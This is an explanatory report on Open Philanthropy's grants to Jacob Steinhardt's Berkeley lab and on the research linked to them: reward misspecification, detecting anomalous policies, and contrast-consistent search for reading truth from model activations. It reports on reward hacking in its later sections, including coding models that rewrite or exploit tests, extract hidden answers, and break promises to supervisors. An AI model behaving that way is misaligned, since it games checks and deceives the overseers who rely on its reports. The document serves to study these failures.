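# Open Philanthropy's grants to Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley group and the alignment research that followed

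## What did Open Philanthropy fund, and which papers can be traced to the money?

Jacob Steinhardt is an assistant professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, where he leads a machine-learning research group. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists his subjects as interpretability, truthfulness, reward hacking and forecasting developments in machine learning. He has also worked for the AI company OpenAI and for Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker. Open Philanthropy recommended five grants between December 2019 and May 2025 to support his students, his teaching, and his group's computing and running costs.

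Open Philanthropy recommends grants, which a donor then pays. Good Ventures, a private foundation, paid most of the grants described here. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its grants since 2014 total more than $4 billion, according to Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of its home page. Steinhardt's group received about 0.1% of that.

A machine-learning model is a program that works from a large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on examples, or lets it try things and scores the results, and adjusts the numbers towards better scores. A language model is trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A prompt is the text a user gives a language model to continue or answer. AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend.

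### The grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | UC Berkeley | $1,111,000 | three years | students working on robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences and other areas of machine learning |
| August 2021 | UC Berkeley | $53,983 | two years | a course on forecasting |
| March 2022 | Hofvarpnir Studios | $1,443,540 | three years | a computing cluster for the lab, shared with the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
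| November 2022 | Jacob Steinhardt | $100,000 | not stated | the lab's operations |
| May 2025 | UC Berkeley | $2,587,634 | three years | computing |

The four grants through 2022 come to $2,708,523, and the 2025 grant brings the total to $5,296,157. About three quarters of the money went to computing.

The first of the five is the lab grant in the strict sense, because it funded the group as a whole and Steinhardt could spend it on students of his choice. It averages about $370,000 a year. Open Philanthropy named broad research areas, including robustness (keeping a model working when its inputs change or somebody tampers with them), value learning (working out what people want from what they do or say), and aggregating preferences (combining the wishes of people who disagree). It also included "other areas of machine learning", which left room for nearly anything else. This mattered because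 most of the work described in later sections concerns language models. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* gives the award date.

Daniel Dewey investigated that grant for Open Philanthropy. He had also investigated an earlier grant at the same university, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, which gave $1,450,016 in October 2017 for four years of work under the professors Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. Open Philanthropy hoped the earlier grant would draw top researchers into alignment and so build a pipeline of younger ones, support technical progress, and help the field grow. The 2019 description doesn't state any such aims, but Open Philanthropy probably had the same ones, given that the investigator and university were the same. If so, papers are only part of what it wanted from the grant. A student who learned the subject at Berkeley and kept working on it elsewhere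 would also count, but a list of publications wouldn't show that.

The course grant is small and differs somewhat from the others. Open Philanthropy had invited applications from people who wanted to develop university courses on subjects related to its grantmaking. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Course Development Support (Jacob Steinhardt)* lists Danny Hernandez and Yan Zhang as his collaborators.

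The totals above overstate what Steinhardt's own group received, because they include a shared compute cluster. According to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*, Hofvarpnir Studios was to build and maintain the cluster for Steinhardt's lab, but researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI would use it too. Open Philanthropy had helped to launch that centre, a separate Berkeley institute under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with $5,555,550. The grants through 2022 come to $1,264,983 without the cluster and $2,708,523 with it, and the group's real share lies somewhere between. It may be nearer the higher figure, because the centre had other computing resources. Open Philanthropy gave $1,126,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports the centre, partly to set up an in-house cluster there.

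Open Philanthropy's two-sentence description of the $100,000 grant for operations gives no date. The date of November 2022 comes from a copied list of its grants. The support for that date is indirect, since it comes from other entries for the same month, such as the one for the Center for AI Safety, that match the award dates Good Ventures publishes.

The last grant is almost as large as the first four combined. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* describes it as a successor to the March 2022 support. The lab is again not the only user, since other people affiliated with Berkeley may run their work on the machines.

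Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute to build, with Steinhardt's lab, a benchmark of how well language models predict real events (a benchmark is a standard test for comparing models). The total excludes this grant because it went to another organisation. The first paper on the benchmark, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (September 2024), acknowledges an Open Philanthropy grant that also covers three years of upkeep. This may well be the same grant, though the funder's description of the $100,000 is undated.

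In that first paper, expert forecasters beat the best language model by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). The gap has since narrowed, but superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, were still ahead of the models in early 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, with parity projected for late 2026. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the benchmark compares a single model's forecast with the median of many human forecasts. Taking the median cancels out much of the individual error, which gives the humans an advantage. The comparison is right for deciding whether one model can replace a panel, but it is harsh on the model if the question is how it compares with a typical expert.

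### Steinhardt's work for the funder

For part of this period, Steinhardt both worked for Open Philanthropy and received its money. In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited outside researchers to propose alignment projects of up to $1 million and two years each. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* sets out four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, better ways of using human feedback, interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a neural network), and truthful and honest AI. Steinhardt wrote the full text of the first, *Measuring and forecasting risks*, with input from Beth Barnes, and abergal (2021), in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, also lists him as a co-author. In a blog post, *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI*, he described the writing as part of his work for Open Philanthropy.

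Open Philanthropy issued the whole call out of concern that AI systems more capable than people might acquire aims nobody intended, and hold on to power in pursuing them. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote that part of the call, thought human supervision could fail if some behaviour was too complex for people to judge. It could also fail if a system learned to deceive its judges, or behaved well in training but badly in situations training hadn't covered.

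In the blog post, Steinhardt argued for measurement on the grounds that most people don't want to build harmful AI but lack a clear idea of how large the risks are and what form they will take. He thought further conceptual argument would do little to persuade machine-learning researchers who found such dangers speculative. It would be "far more convincing", he thought, to produce examples of bad behaviour on purpose and show that it grows as models get more capable. He estimated that good projects in the area could use $10 million or more.

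He also addressed the objection that the worst risks can't be measured until they arrive. For example, a system might follow instructions only while people can shut it down. He replied that researchers can study smaller versions now, for instance by letting a model try to fool weak supervisors such as crowd workers who are short of time. He also pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, whose causes had left measurable traces by December 2005, when subprime mortgages only six months old already had unusual rates of late payment. His reply seems stronger for systems that fool their supervisors than for systems that behave well because they expect a test. A weak supervisor is a fairly good substitute for one whom a future system outclasses, but a system that expects a test is harder to study because the test itself may produce the good behavior.

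Open Philanthropy eventually gave $15,700,072 under the call. Recipients in Steinhardt's research direction include David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. Every recipient had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months and a final report, which is stricter than any terms in the short public descriptions of the Berkeley grants.

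Steinhardt helped define what Open Philanthropy was looking for, so his group's research would be expected to fit the funder's priorities closely, whatever its quality. That makes the fit weaker evidence that the research is good. None of this implies that Steinhardt had a say in the funding for his own lab, and Dewey was the investigator for the 2019 grant.

### What the acknowledgement lines show

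The best public evidence linking a grant to a paper is the acknowledgement line, a sentence near the end of the paper that names its funders. The lines of work covered in the rest of this report build on four papers, and the evidence linking them to the grants differs for each paper.

The clearest link to Open Philanthropy is in the work on reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure it was given while doing worse at what its designers wanted. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt thank Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation for supporting Steinhardt. Kush Bhatia, at Berkeley, had a JP Morgan fellowship. The acknowledgment names no funder for Alexander Pan, the first author, who was at the California Institute of Technology. Even this paper links Open Philanthropy's money only to Steinhardt, although the lab grant was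 meant to pay students.

The paper names Open Philanthropy as a funder but gives no grant number, and dates help only a little in identifying the grant. In his blog post about the call, Steinhardt mentioned a recent conference submission in which agents suddenly learn to "hack" their reward function, which matches this paper. If it is the same one, the main experiments predate the cluster grant of March 2022, and of the five grants only the one from 2019 could plausibly have paid for them. Steinhardt was also working for Open Philanthropy at about that time, and the mention of the funder could also refer to that work, though the lab grant is more likely.

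Contrast-consistent search, a method for extracting knowledge from a language model's internal activity, is connected to Open Philanthropy through its lead author, Collin Burns, who held an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship. The paper's acknowledgements mention no other funding. The fellowship was a separate programme that supported individual doctoral students directly, so Burns's money did not pass through Steinhardt's lab grant. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* gave eleven students about $1,840,000 over five years, or roughly $33,000 per student per year. By Open Philanthropy's figures, the four classes from 2019 to 2022 cost $7,465,000 in total, well above everything in the table of lab grants. The evidence therefore supports crediting contrast-consistent search to Open Philanthropy's funding, but not to the Berkeley grants.

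Erik Jones's work on auditing, which means systematically searching a model for behaviour its developers would want to know about, is also connected to the fellowship, though less directly, through his co-author Aditi Raghunathan. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) acknowledges a National Science Foundation award for the work, a Vitalik Buterin fellowship in AI existential safety for Jones, and an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship for Raghunathan, but not the lab grant. Open Philanthropy had separately given Berkeley $87,829 for Raghunathan's research on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. The paper does not mention that grant either, which may have had nothing to do with this work.

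*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Ruiqi Zhong's first paper on describing in words how two sets of text differ, lists no funding from Open Philanthropy. A joint programme of the National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation supported Zhong. OpenAI provided access to GPT-3, and the TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers specialised chips, provided computing. The paper thanks the Steinhardt group for comments.

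National Science Foundation award 2031985 appears more often in the four acknowledgment lines than any other funding. It supported Steinhardt in the reward-hacking work, Zhong in the text-comparison work, and the auditing project as a whole. Open Philanthropy appears once for Steinhardt and twice through fellowships. None of the four lines lists the lab grant as a student's funding.

The grant may still have supported other students, or the same students in other semesters. These four papers are a small part of the group's output over several years, and they were chosen for their subjects, not as a fair sample. Authors also differ in which funding they list. Still, the only evidence that the 2019 grant produced these particular papers is one line that does not identify the grant.

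### Why the lines cannot settle what the money changed

Even a perfect record of who paid whom would not show what would have happened without the grants, because research groups can move money around. Suppose a professor has two students and one government award that covers only one of them. The professor uses a private grant for the second student, and the first writes a well-known paper and thanks only the government in it. The private grant still mattered, because without it the professor might have split the award between the two students, never taken on the second, or spent months applying for more money.

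Authors may also thank a funder when the work would have gone ahead without its money. Burns might have found another fellowship, and Steinhardt already had the federal award when he and his co-authors thanked Open Philanthropy. Authors who ran their experiments on a shared cluster may leave out its donor because they don't think of it as a funder of the paper. This could be a large omission for Steinhardt's group, which received most of its Open Philanthropy money as computing.

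The lab's accounts would be better evidence because they would show which sources funded each student in each year. A comparison with similar young professors whom Open Philanthropy considered and turned down would be more informative still, though there are few of them and their groups differ in many other ways. Steinhardt's account of what he would have done with less money would also help, but he may be biased as a grantee.

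Later papers are harder to trace to Open Philanthropy's money. In 2023 Schmidt Sciences made Steinhardt an early career fellow in its AI2050 programme, for a project to build AI systems that discover and explain important facts about how other AI systems behave, including how they might fail. This project is close to the auditing and text-comparison research, so papers on those topics since 2023 have at least one other possible source of funding. The largest Open Philanthropy grant to the group, made in May 2025 for computing, is meant to last until about 2028.

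## What happens when an AI system is trained on the wrong reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, and a formula called the reward function scores the result. Training then makes the actions that led to high total scores more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it has learned so far, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

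Designers often can't put what they want into a formula. Pan and colleagues give the example of YouTube, where a heavy emphasis on watch time harmed users' satisfaction. Satisfaction was the true reward, the outcome the designer wants, while watch time was the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in that the system maximises. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward at the expense of the true one.

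By 2022 researchers knew of many examples of reward hacking, mostly from games and small artificial worlds. In one, an agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. But there was little systematic work on when reward hacking happens. Pan and colleagues, with some support from Open Philanthropy, tested whether it gets worse as agents become more capable.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

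Pan and colleagues used four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or at a bottleneck. In the COVID simulation, it sets social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations, trained agents on the proxies alone, and then measured the agents' true reward.

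The proxies contain three kinds of error. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative weights. For example, a city that wants short commutes and low emissions might penalise hard acceleration too lightly. In an ontological error, the proxy measures the same idea with a different quantity, such as judging congestion by average speed when the true reward uses commute time. In an error of scope, the proxy covers too small an area. If a city monitors speed only on its highways, the agent can push congestion onto local streets.

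| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall in larger models? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses average speed, not commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
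| COVID | penalises harm to health too little | misweighting | no | no |
| COVID | ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| Atari | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
| Atari | penalises shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Glucose | uses health risk, not cost | ontological | yes | no |

Capability here mostly means the size of the neural network. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, and the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable values as the smallest, depending on the simulation. Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward in the larger networks. In four of these, true reward fell abruptly at a certain size, and the agent's behavior visibly changed. Pan and colleagues called this a phase transition, after the sudden changes that physicists study, and argued that trends measured in smaller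 models would not reveal it in advance.

They also tried three other forms of capability, each in a single simulation. Letting the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gives the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training on the Atari proxy that underweights smooth movement raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. The table lists that proxy as harmless, but this only means that larger networks did no worse.

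Whether some of the five results count as failures also depends on what one accepts as the true reward. The larger COVID models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because restricting people before they see any sign of an outbreak is unpopular, but many readers would call it good policy. In the glucose case, the true reward was the patient's expected cost, and the larger models lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. With an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The traffic cases are more convincing because it's hard to see who would want the result.

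### The highway merge

In the clearest traffic case, the networks were rewarded for high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge from the ramp, which slows highway cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

An invented example shows how keeping one car waiting on the ramp can improve the proxy, mean speed, while worsening the true reward, which depends on mean travel time. Suppose eleven cars each cover 1,500 m at 25 m/s, taking 60 s. Now suppose one car waits on the ramp for 600 s while the other ten drive at 30 m/s and take 50 s each. Counting the waiting car's speed as zero, the mean speed rises by 9% to 300/11, or 27.3 m/s, but the mean travel time rises to 1,100/11, or 100 s. This happens because a stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, while its waiting time can increase the mean travel time without limit.

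Reward hacking can happen even when the proxy is a good measure to begin with. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they examined. In most cases it was strongly positive, even where hacking occurred. It was lower in fully trained agents than in agents near the start of training, but still high. The exception was the paper's most vivid example, the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative.

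### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

If the true reward is rarely visible in practice, people have to detect reward hacking another way. Pan and colleagues created a test for this called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable, and an unknown one. It has to decide whether the unknown policy is also acceptable without seeing the true reward.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compute the distance between the probabilities that the two policies give to the possible actions. The unknown policy's anomaly score is the average or range of these distances.

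The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. The three detectors in the main results scored between 45.2% and 88.9% across five tasks, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. The detector that did best on the COVID task, with 88.1%, scored only 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks.

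These percentages are based on only 10 to 23 policies per task. The smallest task had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 possible pairs. Two detectors scored 81.0% on it and the third 76.2%, a difference of one pair. One author labelled all the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The trusted networks were also tiny by current standards, and the smallest had a single layer of four units. The experiments therefore show that sudden failures can happen, but give little evidence of how often they would happen in large systems.

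### A definition of hacking, and a way to limit it

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reuses the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations. Cassidy Laidlaw held an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship. The paper's glucose simulation reverses the earlier roles by making the patient's health the true reward and including the cost of insulin in the proxy, which seems more natural.

They define hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs when an agent optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed is therefore a reasonable proxy for commute time, because among ordinary drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The negative correlation in the earlier paper need not contradict this, since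 the correlation depends on which drivers one samples.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward. Let D be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they visit the same situations and take the same actions equally often, and grows quickly if the new one goes where the old one rarely went. Then:

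gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × D))

Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy gain is 1. If D is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, about 0.33. If D is 4, the lower bound is −1, and the true reward may well have fallen. The proxy is therefore more reliable when the agent stays close to familiar behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on a proxy reward minus a penalty for diverging from a base policy. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280, and an agent trained on the proxy alone got −57,380. With the best penalty, the agent got −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. The result was less impressive in the COVID simulation, where the agent got −10.2 with the best penalty, compared with −12.3 for the base policy and −2.7 for an agent trained on the true reward.

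The penalty brought no real improvement over the base policy in the COVID and glucose simulations when it compared only the probabilities of actions, as the Polynomaly detectors do. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal at any one moment, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. This may be partly why the Polynomaly detectors were so unreliable.

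### Reward hacking in language models

Language models can hack a proxy without further training, by revising their output in response to feedback. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Steinhardt studied such feedback loops in 2024. According to *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He He and colleagues, 2024), a model in that study rewrote tweets to get more engagement from a simulated audience, and the tweets became more toxic. The paper distinguishes this from reward hacking in the usual sense, because toxicity is a second objective rather than the one engagement was a proxy for.

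In one experiment, the same model both edited college application essays and judged them, for five rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores stayed high while human readers' scores fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that hadn't seen the earlier drafts gave scores close to the human readers', so the inflation seems to have come from the history the editor and judge shared. GPT-4 showed less of this inflation.

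Most of the newer evidence concerns models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training. The models exploited flaws in tasks between 32% and 170% more often after training, and the increase was much larger in coding tasks than in other tasks.

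In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied why a model behaves well. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, not the o3 that the public used. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then got a task it could complete only by using a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

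The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading invented documents saying that the grader rewards completion, and 9% after reading ones saying that it rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. More training had made honesty depend much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. The evidence comes from one training run, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

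Released models also provide direct evidence. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for this model was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. OpenAI had to approve the publication, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested models on hard coding problems they hadn't seen before, with every way of finding the answers removed. Nearly every model tested still looked for them.

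### Does hacking grow with capability, and does it come suddenly?

The general trend that Pan and colleagues reported has only partly held up. More reinforcement learning on imperfect rewards does seem to produce more hacking, but larger or stronger models often hack less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents visible tests of single features and scored them separately on hidden tests that combine those features. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores, though none closed it. The gap is an imperfect measure of hacking, because an agent that wrote a poor program without gaming the visible tests would also fail the hidden ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less hacking in larger models, and *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, shows no significant trend over time.

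Task difficulty may explain some of this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 leading models, but models with rates near zero hacked more on harder versions of the tasks. Strong models may be less likely to take shortcuts on problems they can solve without them. If so, hacking will seem to fade on a fixed set of tasks as models improve, but it will return when people give those models harder work.

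There is less evidence for sudden jumps with model size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports the closest parallel, in models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The hacking rate was 8% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. The paper calls this pattern "threshold-like", but it had no model between 1.5 and 7 billion, so the rise could also have been steady.

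There is better evidence for sharp changes within a single training run. In the same study, the share of programs that really worked peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while 86% passed the flawed tests. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, went back to solving the problems, and after about 25 steps returned to rewriting the tests with a different method that worked. This happened in all five repetitions for both models. However, models don't always learn to exploit a flawed reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight did so when they had seen no examples of hacking beforehand.

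The claim that such changes come with little warning now looks too strong, at least for known loopholes. Beigi and colleagues regularly showed their model faulty programs that pass the tests, and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how. Clear answers to all three became common about 40 steps before frequent hacking began. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used 325 training runs to study when a model first hacks in at least half of its attempts. The timing varied even between repeats of the same run, but a simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the typical timing for a larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model.

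Both methods work only if researchers already know about the loophole and can detect it. In the traffic simulation, the larger networks exploited a loophole in a reward that looked sensible, and neither method would have helped a designer who had not thought of a car stopping on the ramp.

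## Can a language model's knowledge be read from its activations?

Training that rewards pleasing answers can lead a language model to give false ones, even when it has the information to give true ones. Training a model to imitate human text can have the same effect, because it learns to repeat common misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations instead of its answers. Steinhardt was a co-author, and Collin Burns held the Open Philanthropy fellowship.

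Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model knows or believes anything. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) set that question aside in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They require only that something in the model makes its predictions consistently successful, and this section uses "knowledge" in that modest sense.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers computes new numbers from the previous ones. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations, leaving the model unchanged. They usually use statements already labelled true or false, and look for a weighting of the activations that separates the two groups. But nobody can supply reliable labels for questions that a future model could answer better than people can,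 so Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that needs no labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps.

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
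2. Compute the mean activation of all the "Yes" versions and subtract it from each of them. Do the same for the "No" versions. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the rule perfectly by detecting which word comes last.
3. Turn each set of activations into a probability with a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b). Here φ(x) is the list of activations after the subtraction, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
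4. Adjust θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that always gives 0.5. The second term, for confidence, penalises such a probe by requiring at least one of the two probabilities to be low. The score for "Yes" is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and a score above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

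Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The score for "Yes" is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. If the probe gives 0.5 to both versions, the consistency term is zero but the loss is 0.25.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe with all its answers reversed can do equally well. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations against the correct answers in the test set and kept the better one. This gave CCS a little help from labels and ensured that no probe could score below 50%. They also described a way to identify the "true" end without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it in their main tests.

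### What the tests found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, common sense and questions about a passage. They compared CCS with the models' own answers, after shifting the threshold so that each model gave the two possible answers equally often. They also trained a supervised probe on the correct labels as a rough upper limit.

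| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the models' own answers by four percentage points on average, about a quarter of the gap between those answers and the supervised probe. More than half of that gain comes from T5. Without T5, CCS averages 71.1% and the models' own answers average 69.3%.

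Still, it was surprising that a probe trained without labels could compete at all. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews also averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that models represent truth in a similar way across tasks.

The test closest to their purpose used misleading prompts. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to imitate the errors. Most of the models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seemed to give false answers while still representing the true ones. However, a footnote in the paper reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the long prefix may simply have confused the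 model. In that case, the test shows that CCS can handle unusual prompts but provides little evidence about lying. The result also depended on the probe's location in the network. In UnifiedQA's decoder, which produces the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Does the method find knowledge or something else?

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved that a great many features of a model other than truth could satisfy the consistency rule, contrary to what Burns and colleagues had argued. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. Suppose a probe gives h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0 and the probe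 has the lowest possible loss. Its final score is h, which has nothing to do with the right answer.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may also be unable to express a given property. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both points, so how much the objection matters in practice depends on their experiments.

In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes on the model's activations, varying only the random starting values. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

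*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for this. Both versions of a question end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities, which produces a high loss. But models also seem to represent combinations of features, such as "Banana with the label positive, or Shed with the label negative". That combination is true of exactly one version in each pair, so it satisfies the rule just as truth does.

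A more realistic experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert on film reviews. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did badly on the reviews. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer Alice would give to company questions she had not yet answered, but did well on the other topics.

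Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. They expected later methods to have similar trouble, because a capable model can simulate what many different people believe, and each set of simulated beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. Their evidence for this broader claim is weaker. As they point out, the probe in the first Alice experiment may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the label, which requires no representation of beliefs.

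Critics also questioned whether the consistency rule contributes much. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that CCS owes most of its accuracy to the contrast pairs, the two versions of each question. Without the consistency rule, one can subtract the activations of one version from those of the other and use principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences vary most. Burns and colleagues had tried this, and it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

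Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the loss separately on Llama-2-7b. On statements about cities, full CCS was 99% accurate, the confidence term alone 98% and the consistency term alone 70%. The confidence term favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and truth is often one of these in a set of contrast pairs. This explains why CCS works on clean data and why it can instead find a prominent but irrelevant feature when the data contains one.

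Two further objections concern the data. Burns and colleagues used training sets in which each answer was correct equally often, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that the method can fail without that balance. This is probably because, if "Yes" is nearly always right, subtracting the mean of the "Yes" versions removes information about truth as well as about the word. Somebody who doesn't know the answers can't easily check the balance. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. They argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth, so good results on one dataset are a poor reason to trust it on another.

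### Replies and repairs

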